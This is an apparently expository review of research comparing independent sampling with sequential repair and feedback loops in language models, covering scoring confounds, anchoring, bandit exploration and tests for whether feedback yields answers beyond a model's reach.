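A comparison that uses the same unit of compute can still be unfair if the methods follow different stopping rules. Early stopping may account for some of the tokens that self-repair saved on HumanEval. If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the process stops at the first success or after n attempts, it makes (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p attempts on average. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, that is 2.8 attempts instead of 5. A loop whose history had no effect would therefore appear to save 45% of the compute if independent sampling always used its full allowance. Independent sampling can save the same amount by making its attempts one at a time, but it then loses its advantage in elapsed time, so a fair comparison shouldn't credit it with both.

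Another mismatch arises when researchers score one method by its best attempt and the other by its last. In the same example, independent sampling would score 83% and the loop 30%, although the two policies are identical.

Scoring independent sampling by its best attempt also assumes that the best attempt can always be identified. When the answers can't be checked, the score should instead be based on the answer picked by a rule that a user could apply, even if the rule sometimes picks a wrong one. If the rule needs model calls, the compute they use should also count toward the budget.

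### Any correct answer against the last answer

*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares parallel sampling with sequential refinement on five benchmarks, giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same number of calls for each method. SearchQA has short questions with text from web searches, OfficeQA has questions about US Treasury documents, and DocVQA has questions about images of document pages. LiveMath is a multiple-choice test on recent mathematics papers, and SpreadsheetBench asks the model to edit workbooks.

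Both methods started from the same first answer to each task. Parallel sampling added independent attempts and counted the task as solved if any attempt was correct. In sequential refinement, the model was given the task and the previous response for each new attempt, and only the last response counted. The table also shows the score of an evolved skill, a file of instructions that GPT-5.5 had improved beforehand using training tasks.

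| Benchmark (tasks) | Attempts per task | Single attempt | Parallel, any correct | Sequential, last response | Evolved skill, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (1,400) | 2 to 6 | 75.6% | 77.5% | 75.8% | 77.9% |
| OfficeQA (148) | 6 | 62.8% | 69.6% | 62.2% | 69.6% |
| DocVQA (374) | 4 | 92.0% | 94.1% | 91.4% | No better skill found |
| LiveMath (106) | 8 | 49.1% | 68.9% | 48.1% | 42.5% |
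| SpreadsheetBench (281) | 4 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 45.2% | 85.8% |

Parallel sampling beats sequential refinement on all five benchmarks, but mostly because of the scoring. Parallel sampling is scored on its best attempt, so its score can't fall below that of the first, while sequential refinement is scored on its last response, which can be worse than its first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel score assumes perfect selection and is therefore an upper bound. If only the last of several independent attempts counted, parallel sampling should score about the same as a single attempt. By that measure, the two methods are within one point of each other on four benchmarks.

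The exception is SpreadsheetBench, where the number of correct last responses fell at every step, from 142 to 138, 134 and 127. The scoring rule can't explain this, because the sequential method follows the same rule at every step. Revising without being told what was wrong seems to have made the spreadsheets worse.

If any correct response counted, sequential refinement would score at least as high as the best point on its last-response curve. On LiveMath, that curve rose from 49.1% to 55.7% after three responses, fell to 41.5% after seven and ended at 48.1%. Parallel sampling's lead under equal scoring would therefore be at most 13.2 points, compared with 20.8 in the table. On SpreadsheetBench it would be at most 4.3 points instead of 9.6.

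Counting a question as solved if any attempt is correct is especially misleading on LiveMath, because its questions have five options. Eight random guesses would include the right option 83% of the time.

The unit of compute matters much less in this comparison, because the prompt for each sequential attempt included only one earlier response and so didn't keep growing. If all the responses were equally long and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, six sequential attempts would cost the same as seven independent ones. The prompts also included no rewards, so the results are evidence about revision without feedback and don't show how a loop with rewards would perform.

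The evolved skill did come from feedback. In each of up to ten rounds, GPT-5.5 attempted about 40 training tasks. A second call read records of these attempts, including success labels and error reports from the checker, and proposed up to four edits to the instructions. Liu and colleagues kept a new version only if it did no worse on a separate set of validation tasks. The model's weights stayed frozen. All later tasks share the compute used in this process, unlike in a loop that starts afresh on each problem.

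For SearchQA, the process took 2,750 calls. Spread over the 1,400 test questions, this brings the skill's total to about three calls per question, compared with 4.5 for parallel sampling, and the skill solved six more questions. On the 548 questions that received all six parallel attempts, both methods used about six calls per question, and parallel sampling solved six more. Which method does better therefore depends on how many questions the learning calls are spread over. Neither margin means much, especially as parallel sampling had a perfect selector. When Liu and colleagues ran the skill three times on a fixed set of 100 questions, it scored 1.7 points lower than the original instructions.

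On SpreadsheetBench, no plausible change in the unit of compute would remove the skill's 31-point lead over parallel sampling. One recurring error was writing formulas into cells where the checker needed computed values, so it read the cells as empty. The evolved skill includes instructions to write the values, save the workbook, reopen it and check the required cells. Independent attempts never received the error reports, and three more attempts solved only 12 more tasks.

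### The same cap with different bills

Yang and colleagues compared methods under the same limit on output tokens, then reported what each one cost. They tested five low-priced models on 350 tasks: 60 in competition mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 in simulated everyday apps, and 30 on the command line. They fixed the tasks before running any of the methods. They used Claude Opus 5.5, answering each task once, as a stronger reference model.

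On mathematics and programming, a single answer could use up to 131,072 output tokens, including reasoning. The other methods had limits of two or four times that amount:

- Two answers (2×): the model answers twice, and a majority vote in mathematics or the example tests in programming choose one.
- Three answers and a judge (4×): the same model reads its three answers and picks one.
- Revision (4×): the model answers, criticises its answer and, if it finds a fault, writes a new one.

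In programming, a single attempt could include up to 64 model calls, and the model could run its program on the example tests before submitting it. Counting attempts would therefore miss much of the feedback and revision within them. Time limits rose in proportion to token limits, so the parallel methods gained no advantage from being able to run their attempts at the same time.

The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on mathematics.

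| Method | Token limit | Problems solved (of 60) | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1× | 46 | $0.051 |
| Two answers | 2× | 47 | $0.098 |
| Three answers and a judge | 4× | 52 | $0.176 |
| Revision | 4× | 48 | $0.096 |

When the methods were matched by token limit, three answers and a judge solved four more problems than revision. But revision used much less of its limit, because it stopped whenever the critique approved the first answer. It used about as many tokens as two-answer voting and solved one more problem. Two-answer voting is a weak baseline, though, because ties go to the earlier answer, so it can't improve on the first answer unless that answer is missing.

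These differences are also small. Each method ran only once per task, and the judge's six-problem gain over a single answer wasn't statistically significant after Yang and colleagues corrected for their 44 comparisons. One of revision's two gains came from replacing an answer cut off at the token limit, so revision repaired only one completed answer.

#### The cost of an imperfect selector

The three-answer runs show how much a perfect selector would have changed the results. Yang and colleagues applied other selection methods to the saved answers without generating new ones. The programming column combines all five models on 100 tasks, and the mathematics column covers the 292 cases with three complete answers.

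| How the final answer is chosen | Programming (500) | Mathematics (292) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 457 | 209 |
| Example tests in programming, majority vote in mathematics | 453 | 182 |
| Model as judge | 376 | 185 |
| Model as judge, keeping the first available answer if the judge fails | 437 | 186 |

In programming, assuming a perfect selector would have overstated the result by only four cases out of 500, because selecting with the example tests was almost as good. In mathematics, where there were no tests to run, the same assumption would have added 27 cases to the vote's total, or about nine percentage points, which is enough to be seriously misleading.

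The judge did poorly in programming mainly because it often returned no usable selection, and the original rules then submitted nothing. As a result, it appeared to lower accuracy by 8.6 points compared with single answers, which solved 419 cases. Submitting the first available answer whenever the judge returned no usable selection turned this into a gain of 3.6 points at the same cost. Using the example tests instead did better still and needed no judge, which saved between 12% and 49% of the cost of model calls, depending on the model.

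#### Prices and failed runs

Even with the same answers and selection rule, the better choice of model can depend on the price. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours. At peak prices, Flash with three answers and a judge solved 52 mathematics problems at $0.176 each, and Opus 5.5 solved 57 at $0.103 each, so Opus was cheaper and more accurate. At half price, Flash cost $0.088 per problem, and a user could reasonably choose it to save money despite its lower accuracy.

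On the app and command-line tasks, actions change the environment, so the model can't simply discard a bad attempt. In Yang and colleagues' parallel methods, the model therefore drafted two or four plans, chose one and carried it out once, so these methods differ from best-of-n. In the revision method, the model reviewed its progress after every two steps, which lowered Flash's score on the app tasks from 78 to 55 out of 160 and raised its cost by half.

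On these tasks, a method could look cheap because its runs failed early. MiniMax M2.5 solved 19 of the 160 app tasks with a single run, but only one when it had to draft two plans first, because it failed to produce a usable plan or choice on the other 159. Those runs ended early, so the average cost per task fell from $0.094 to $0.001, and the cost per solved task fell from about $0.80 to under $0.25.

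## How earlier attempts and feedback change the next attempt

When both methods have the same budget, a loop can beat independent sampling only if the history improves its later attempts. The possible improvement depends on what the feedback reveals. Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and a checker recognises the right one. Independent guesses need 100 attempts on average. Guesses that never repeat need 50.5 on average, because the right number is equally likely to turn up anywhere from the first guess to the hundredth. If the checker also indicates whether a guess is too high or too low, the guesser can pick the middle of the remaining range each time, which removes about half of the candidates per guess and finds the answer in at most 7 attempts.

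Learning only that an attempt failed rules out one candidate, so remembering failures helps little when there are few attempts. With 100 equally likely candidates and 20 attempts, independent guesses succeed with probability 18%, and guesses that never repeat succeed with probability 20%. Memory helps more if a model keeps making the same mistake. If it gives one particular wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 1% of the time, independent sampling still takes 100 attempts on average, but a loop that never repeats that wrong answer takes about 11.

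The history can also make later attempts worse. If a guesser in the 100-candidate problem copies its last failed guess half the time and makes a fresh guess otherwise, the average number of attempts needed rises from 100 to 199. Anchoring, the tendency of a model to repeat its earlier attempt with small changes, has much the same effect. A loop therefore does better than independent sampling only if it gains more from the information in its history than it loses through copying.

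### Anchoring in small code models

*Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a July 2026 preprint by independent researcher Yuvraj Verma, measures the gain and the loss separately. Verma registered the hypotheses and decision rules before running the experiments. The experiments tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code-writing model from Alibaba, in versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on MBPP+, a benchmark of 378 short Python tasks.

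Each model first wrote one program per task with greedy decoding. If the program failed, the model got up to eight retries at a temperature of 0.8, and it stopped as soon as one passed. Verma ran the retries under four conditions:

- Blind resampling: the model gets the original prompt again.
- Placebo: the model also gets its failed program and a notice that it was incorrect, without any details.
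- Test output: the model gets its failed program, an input on which it failed, the expected value and the value the program returned.
- Reflection: the model gets the same test output and must explain the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

Comparing the placebo with blind resampling shows how much a model is helped or hurt by rereading its own failed program. Comparing the test output with the placebo shows what the diagnostic information adds. The table gives the share of tasks solved within eight retries, with output tokens in brackets.

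| Model size | First program alone | Blind resampling | Placebo | Test output | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% (63,000) | 68.8% (90,000) | 68.8% (129,000) | 68.8% (345,000) |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% (76,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 74.3% (284,000) |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% (49,000) | 80.2% (59,000) | 81.0% (55,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

With test output, the smallest model scored 12.2 points higher than with a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than with blind resampling, and it used twice as many output tokens as blind resampling. The placebo was significantly worse than blind resampling for the two smaller models, and the differences at 7 billion parameters were too small to distinguish from chance. The token counts leave out the tokens the model processes when it rereads the failed program, so they understate the advantage of blind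 resampling.

The test output scored 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points above the placebo at the three sizes, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The 2.6-point gain is only ten tasks, so a small benefit is still possible. But the design already favoured the test output, because Verma took the failing inputs from the same tests that decided whether a program passed.

#### How Verma measured copying

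To test whether anchoring caused the penalty, Verma compared the text of each program with the one before it and counted the two as nearly identical if their similarity score was above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling.

High similarity isn't always a fault, since a good repair may change a single character in a 20-line program and still count as nearly identical. The case for anchoring therefore depends on both similarity and the number of tasks solved. The conditions with the most copying also solved fewer tasks.

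The penalty is modest for such heavy copying, probably because later retries help less than early ones. About half of the total gain came from the first two retries, and by the seventh, retries added almost nothing. A loop that wastes half of its eight retries on copies therefore loses much less than half of the gain.

Reflection cut the share of nearly identical retries by about a third. Among the three conditions that included the failed program, it solved the most tasks at 3 and 7 billion parameters and tied with the others at 1.5 billion. But it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as blind resampling and never did significantly better.

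#### Other explanations

To test whether longer prompts alone confuse small models, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt, chosen either at random or for relevance. Pass rates changed by at most 2.4 points in either direction, and no change was significant. Verma concludes that the harm comes from the model's own failed attempt, not from the extra code. However, the examples seem to have been added to the prompt for the first program, whereas the penalty arises on retries. Showing a failed program from a different task before each retry would have been a closer control.

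Compressing the models to fit on a home computer didn't cause the effect either. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 6.3 points with test output when its weights were uncompressed, compared with 6.1 when they were compressed, and it copied just as much. DeepSeek-Coder, a separate model family, showed the same penalty, which was largest in the smallest version.

Across all six combinations of model and precision, the placebo's penalty was smaller when the first program was more often right, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma argues that anchoring does less harm when the attempt a model anchors to is better. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, though, because a model that solves 71% of the tasks on its first attempt can only lose ground on the other 29%. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the penalty by the share of tasks the model failed at first.

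| Model | Solved by first program | Placebo's penalty | Penalty as a share of initial failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 points | 17% |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 points | 18% |
| Qwen 1.5B, compressed | 56.6% | 6.1 points | 14% |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 points | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 points | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 points | 7% |

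After this correction, the penalty is about the same for models that solve 20% and 60% of tasks on their first attempt, and it is smaller only for the two largest models. Size may therefore matter separately from the quality of the first attempt, but this is hard to tell with so few models. Verma also treats the correlation as a description rather than a law.

These models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are short functions, so the result may not carry over to a frontier model working on a large codebase. The loop also had no graded reward, so an attempt that failed one test counted the same as one that failed them all, and the history never contained a partial success to build on.

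*Falsification, Not Exposure*, which tested similarly small models, found, unlike Verma, that adding facts observed when running the program made up the deficit caused by showing the program alone. But the combination only tied with blind resampling, so neither experiment found that feedback beats an equal number of fresh attempts.

### Repair with larger models

The evidence for repair is stronger with larger models. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, an April 2026 preprint, repair matched or beat independent sampling for three of the four models tested with both methods. The table shows the share of the 164 HumanEval problems solved within five attempts and the total tokens, input plus output, that each method used.

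| Model | Repair | Independent sampling | Tokens for repair | Tokens for independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Compared with independent sampling, repair solved five fewer problems with the weakest model, six more with Llama 4 Scout, four more with Llama 3.3 70B, and the same number with Qwen3. This pattern fits Verma's finding that the penalty shrinks in better models. But each difference comes from a single run, and only the repair loop used greedy decoding.

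The repair loop used greedy decoding while the independent samples used a temperature of 0.8, and it is hard to predict which method this difference helped. Greedy decoding probably gave the loop a better first program than a typical random sample, but it could also make the loop repeat itself later. The repair prompt contained only the problem, the last program and its error message, so a model that returned its program unchanged would get the same prompt again and give the same answer. Verma used a temperature of 0.8 for all retries, which made the comparison cleaner, though with weaker models. Running the repair loop at 0.8 would have settled the question, but *How Many Tries Does It Take?* leaves that to future work.

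In the same experiments, models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong result. The message for an undefined name identifies almost exactly what to fix, while an assertion error often shows only that something is wrong. However, undefined names may also be careless slips that a fresh attempt would usually avoid, and the paper doesn't compare repair with independent sampling for each type of error.

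Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to work through the error step by step also helped repair. Two rounds of repair raised its pass rate by 12.2 points with this prompt, compared with 6.7 with a minimal prompt. Some of that difference may be noise, because the model's pass rate before any repair varied by three points between the runs.

### Graded feedback in a search for chess motifs

All these loops end once a program passes its tests. Press and Golubev studied a search with a graded reward and no final right answer in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026). They asked models to write short Python programs that each detect a motif, a feature of a chess position such as an advanced pawn or a trapped bishop. A program's reward is the difference between how often it detects its motif in 100,000 winning positions and in 100,000 losing ones.

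The loop keeps a motif if this difference exceeds one percentage point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a stronger one. Each new prompt contains recent proposals with their scores, the motifs kept so far and example positions where earlier proposals failed. At the end, Press and Golubev test how well the collected motifs separate good continuations from bad ones in 100 new positions.

They ran an ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes) in which every version used about the same total number of input and output tokens. One version showed the model its earlier proposals but no scores or other feedback. Another drew every proposal independently. The table gives the average test score over three runs, from 0 to 100.

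| Model | Full feedback | Earlier proposals only | Independent proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 16.9 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 14.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 19.3 | 19.4 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.9 | 11.1 | 13.7 |

Full feedback beat independent proposals for three of the four models. For Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.2, it also beat the version without scores, which suggests that the feedback itself was useful. For Kimi K3, seeing the earlier proposals was enough, perhaps because it helped the model avoid duplicates. Avoiding duplicates helps in a search for a varied collection, even without scores.

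In another ablation, with one run per condition and roughly matched tokens, independent proposals instead beat the full loop for all three proprietary models. The scores were 16.0 to 10.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 20.7 to 15.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 14.8 to 8.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, the only model in both ablations, again did better with the loop, by 23.9 to 14.5.

These results therefore don't fit the simple idea that stronger models make better use of feedback. Single runs are noisy, but the three models' losses are similar in size. Counting a token read the same as a token written also favours independent proposals, because their prompts are short. The loop stopped after at most 32 proposals in this ablation, while Press and Golubev's main experiments used 100. In those longer runs, the loop scored 29.6 with Fable 5 and 29.1 with Opus 5, far above either method's score in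 the short runs. Press and Golubev didn't run independent proposals at that length, so it is unclear whether the loop would have overtaken that method.

More feedback wasn't always better. When Press and Golubev removed from the feedback the positions on which earlier motifs had failed, Opus 5's score rose from 15.3 to 24.4, while GLM-5.2's fell from 23.9 to 16.4. These are also single runs, but they suggest that the same kind of feedback can help one model and hurt another.

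### Three explanations for the gap in reasoning models

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested why sequential attempts do worse than parallel ones. They used models from 2025 that reason at length before answering (Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs). They tested these models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

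In the sequential version, the model saw either its last answer or all its earlier answers. It did not see the reasoning behind them, except that Gemini saw a summary. It was then prompted to answer again, or to find problems with its answer and improve it. On programming problems, some loops also gave the model errors from the example tests. Independent sampling did better in both domains, even though a sequential model could in principle match it by ignoring the history. Gu and colleagues considered three possible reasons.

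#### Selection

Because the chains normally submitted their last answer, Gu and colleagues applied the same selection rule to both methods. In mathematics, a majority vote made the sequential results smoother but no better. When a perfect checker chose the answer, the gap remained and sometimes grew. In programming, selection narrowed the gap but didn't close it. It helped because some chains had replaced a correct program with a wrong one. The scoring rule can't explain all of the gap between these methods, although it explained most of the gap in GPT-5.5's results on five benchmarks.

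#### Prompt length

Sequential prompts are longer, which might reduce the quality of the answers. Gu and colleagues tested this by putting unrelated code in front of programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems with no added code and 63.2% with about 32,000 tokens of added code. With the best of eight attempts, it solved 77.8% in both cases. Chains that kept only the last answer did worse than independent sampling even though their prompts were about as short. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the worse results, although a model can probably ignore unrelated code more easily than its own wrong solution to the same problem.

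#### Exploration

The remaining explanation is that models explore less when they can see their earlier answers. In a chain by Qwen3-14B on an AIME problem whose answer is 735, the seventh and eighth solutions made the same false assumption in nearly the same words, and both ended at 147. On a programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, despite receiving an error from the same test each time.

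Gu and colleagues also compared whole sets of solutions, using a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on programming problems, the average similarity was 0.88 between independent solutions and 0.96 between solutions in a chain. Solutions in a chain were more similar than independent ones for every model they tested. Models also reasoned less when the prompt included earlier answers. With up to eight solutions in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned for fewer than 2,000 tokens on average.

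Similarity alone can't show that exploration is the cause, since a chain that keeps repeating a correct answer also scores high on similarity. In a more informative experiment, Gu and colleagues put several earlier solutions in the prompt and drew many attempts in parallel from it. More history improved the result when they drew only one attempt, but the prompt without history gave the best result when they drew many and picked the best.

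An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an independent attempt solves any problem with probability 0.4. With a history in the prompt, the model solves half of the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the other half, because it is stuck on a wrong approach. A single attempt then succeeds 45% of the time on average, compared with 40% without the history. But eight attempts solve about 50% of the problems with the history and 98% without it.

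#### Better feedback and copying

Gu and colleagues then gave the sequential chains errors from all the tests, including the hidden ones that decide whether a program counts as correct. A chain could no longer stop after passing only the easy example tests, and every failed attempt produced an error. With this feedback, the chains caught up with independent sampling for two of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. On hard problems, independent sampling mostly still did better.

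Both methods used the hidden tests here, so the comparison is fair, but a user would rarely have such tests. The result shows that better feedback can make up for the variety lost by seeing earlier attempts. It doesn't show that the loop is better than best-of-n, because the loop only caught up.

Gu and colleagues found attention patterns in Qwen3-14B typical of induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. The patterns linked the new solution to all the earlier ones, right or wrong, which is a plausible mechanism for anchoring. The mixture account offers another, in which the model treats earlier answers as evidence about the policy it should continue. The attention maps come from a few examples in one model, and Gu and colleagues didn't switch the heads off to see whether the answers became more varied.

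### What a long history preserves and suppresses

Copying is useful when the earlier attempt is partly right. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, separated its good and bad effects with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which clues determine every cell of a grid. After each attempt, a program named up to four wrong cells and gave their correct values. This is far richer feedback than a score. For three small open models, Choi and colleagues then measured:

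- how many correct cells stayed correct
- how many of the named cells the model corrected
- how many other wrong cells it corrected by its own reasoning

Over ten rounds, the models kept more than 90% of their correct cells. But as the conversation grew longer, they corrected fewer of the cells that the feedback named, and the share of other errors they fixed eventually fell below 10%. To test whether the history caused this, Choi and colleagues regenerated each response from a prompt with only the puzzle, the latest attempt and the latest feedback. The full history helped the models preserve correct cells, but it made two of the three worse at fixing errors that the feedback hadn't named. Whether it helped them follow the explicit corrections depended on the model.

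Choi and colleagues therefore tried editing the mistake in the model's previous response, deleting the text that depended on it and letting the model continue from there. GPT-5-mini made the edits, using feedback from an agent that knew the right answers. On GPQA's science questions, Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 eventually solved 53.2% with this method and 27.0% with ordinary feedback messages.

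Most of this model's gain came from making the correction explicit in the solution rather than from removing the faulty text, since another version solved 51.6% with the edited response in a new message and the full faulty history still in the prompt. The larger Qwen2.5 model showed the opposite pattern on difficult mathematics problems. It solved 86.2% with ordinary feedback, 85.8% with the edited response added to the history and 92.8% when it continued directly from the edited text.

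### Exploration in bandit tasks

A loop can also get stuck when its attempts contain no text to copy. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on simple bandit problems. In the main task, the model chose among five buttons. One gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others gave one 40% of the time. The model didn't know these rates and had to learn them from the history of its choices and rewards.

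With a basic prompt, in more than 60% of its 500-round runs, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it. It behaved much like a greedy algorithm, which tries every button once and then always picks the one with the highest average so far. If the best button pays nothing on its first try and at least one other button pays, the greedy algorithm never tries the best one again. On this task, that happens with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%. Some other configurations instead chose all the buttons about equally often and never settled on the best.

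Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the story, the wording, the format of the history, the form of the answer and the use of written reasoning. The only configuration that explored well used GPT-4, a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and a summary of each button's average reward and number of tries. Without the summary, the same configuration failed. GPT-4 could therefore choose sensibly when a program had calculated these figures, but it couldn't reliably work them out from a raw list of rewards. Such summaries are harder to make when every attempt is a different program or proof.

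Later work found improvements, but not a general solution. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4 did best among the prompts tested when explicitly told to explore, while prompts without that instruction often led models to commit early to a poor option. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) still describes short-sighted, greedy choices as the default for most models. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that reasoning models beat comparable models without reasoning, and that models could pick the best option from the history in small tasks but did worse in moderately sized ones. Models were also good at the more limited task of suggesting a short list of promising options from a large set, which a standard bandit algorithm could then test.

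According to the survey in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), reasoning makes models behave more like humans in simple bandits with fixed payoffs, but in more complex bandits they still struggle with directed exploration, which means choosing an option because it is uncertain. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the meanings of the options' labels bias which options a model explores. In a real task, prior knowledge about these labels can lead a model to a good answer, but it can also keep the model from trying an option that sounds unpromising.

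### Repeated strategies in recent agents

Agents that work through a command line receive much richer observations than a bandit player does. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) changed the agents' environment so that a strategy that used to work stopped working, then counted how often an agent repeated it or tried a superficial variation based on the same assumption.

| Model | Runs with at least one such retry | Chance that one retry leads directly to another |
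|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.4% | 10% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 40% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.1% | 35% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7% | 45% |

Repetition is therefore uncommon in the best of these models, and several of them usually changed strategy after one retry. GPT-5.4-mini rarely got into a loop, but once it did, it was about as likely to continue as to stop. These figures aren't comparable with Verma's share of nearly identical programs, because they count runs and compare strategies instead of text. Every model succeeded more often when it diagnosed the problem before changing strategy than when it changed strategy without a diagnosis. The diagnosis may have caused the success, or the easier tasks may also have been easier to diagnose.

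A system can avoid repeating a failed step and still narrow its search too early. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tracked ten long runs in which AI agents looked for training methods to correct unwanted behaviour in other models. It grouped the proposed methods into seven to ten families for each problem and measured how evenly the agents' ideas were spread among them. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even, the value stayed near 0.5, about as varied as using only three families equally often, and fell slightly during the runs.

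The best-so-far score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. Later attempts were more alike and added the other 20%. This narrowing may have kept the agents from finding better methods, but a best-so-far curve usually flattens even when every attempt is independent. A control with agents that never saw the earlier results could show how much of the slowdown came from the history.

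## Whether feedback finds answers that independent sampling misses

A feedback loop that only searches should find the same answers as independent sampling, but sooner. If the model learns from its rewards, the loop should sometimes find answers that independent attempts would practically never produce. To tell these cases apart, we need to know which answers the model could already produce without feedback.

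In principle, a language model could produce nearly any answer that a feedback loop finds without the feedback, because at an ordinary temperature it gives almost every string of words some probability, however small. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking words uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution, though not within any realistic number of attempts. The claim that a loop only finds what the model could already produce is therefore uninformative unless it specifies a number of attempts.

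### A threshold for being within reach

Suppose a model has a 1/n chance of giving a particular answer on each attempt. The probability that n independent attempts all miss it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, unless n is very small. So n attempts find the answer about 63% of the time. The table shows how quickly this changes when the chance per attempt is above or below 1/n.

| Chance per attempt | Chance of appearing at least once in n attempts |
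|---|---|
| 3/n | 95% |
| 1/n | 63% |
| 1/(10n) | 10% |
| 1/(100n) | 1% |

An answer can reasonably be called within reach at a budget of n attempts if its chance per attempt is at least 1/n, and out of reach if its chance is far below that. An answer that turns up once in 5,000 attempts is out of reach with a budget of 50 attempts but within reach with 10,000. Many differently worded solutions can end in the same answer, so its chance is the sum of their probabilities.

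Researchers have to estimate the chance that an independent attempt succeeds from samples. If N attempts all fail, that chance is probably below 3/N, because a chance of 3/N would produce N failures in a row only about 5% of the time. After 1,024 failures, the chance is probably below 0.3%. It could still be 0.1%, in which case at least one of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

If a loop of n attempts regularly finds answers whose chance under the blank prompt is far below 1/n, it has gained something from its history that n independent attempts can't provide. This isn't yet proof of learning, because on the mixture account a loop can first find a rare policy and then succeed with it, although it can't do better than that policy.

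### Five tests

Several experiments can help to separate search from learning. The table gives the result one would expect in each case.

| Test | If the loop only searches | If the model learns from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a much larger independent sample | The sample contains nearly all the answers the loop found | The sample still misses many of them |
| Measure the winning answer's chance under the blank prompt | It is not far below 1/n | It is far below 1/n, and the history raises it |
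| Draw the correct answer at random | The loop does no better than guessing | The loop does much better than guessing |
| Shuffle the rewards among the attempts | The loop does as well as before | The loop does worse |
| Present new inputs after the feedback | The first attempt at a new input is no better | The first attempt at a new input improves |

#### A larger independent sample

Song and colleagues' loop solved 90% of the Game of 24 puzzles in 50 attempts, while 50 independent attempts solved 49%. They didn't report results for 500 independent attempts. If each independent attempt has a 0.5% chance of solving a puzzle, 50 attempts have a 22% chance of solving it and 500 have a 92% chance. The loop may therefore have found answers that 50 independent attempts would usually miss but 500 would usually find.

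A large sample can contain a correct answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems their models had solved. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. Guessing was therefore not the main explanation for these correct answers, but the check is necessary whenever answers are short.

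The best-known use of this test is on reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights. Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but untrained models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. They concluded that training mostly increases how often a model gives answers it could already reach. The main reply, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), gives a counterexample in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of a family of synthetic problems in 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages.

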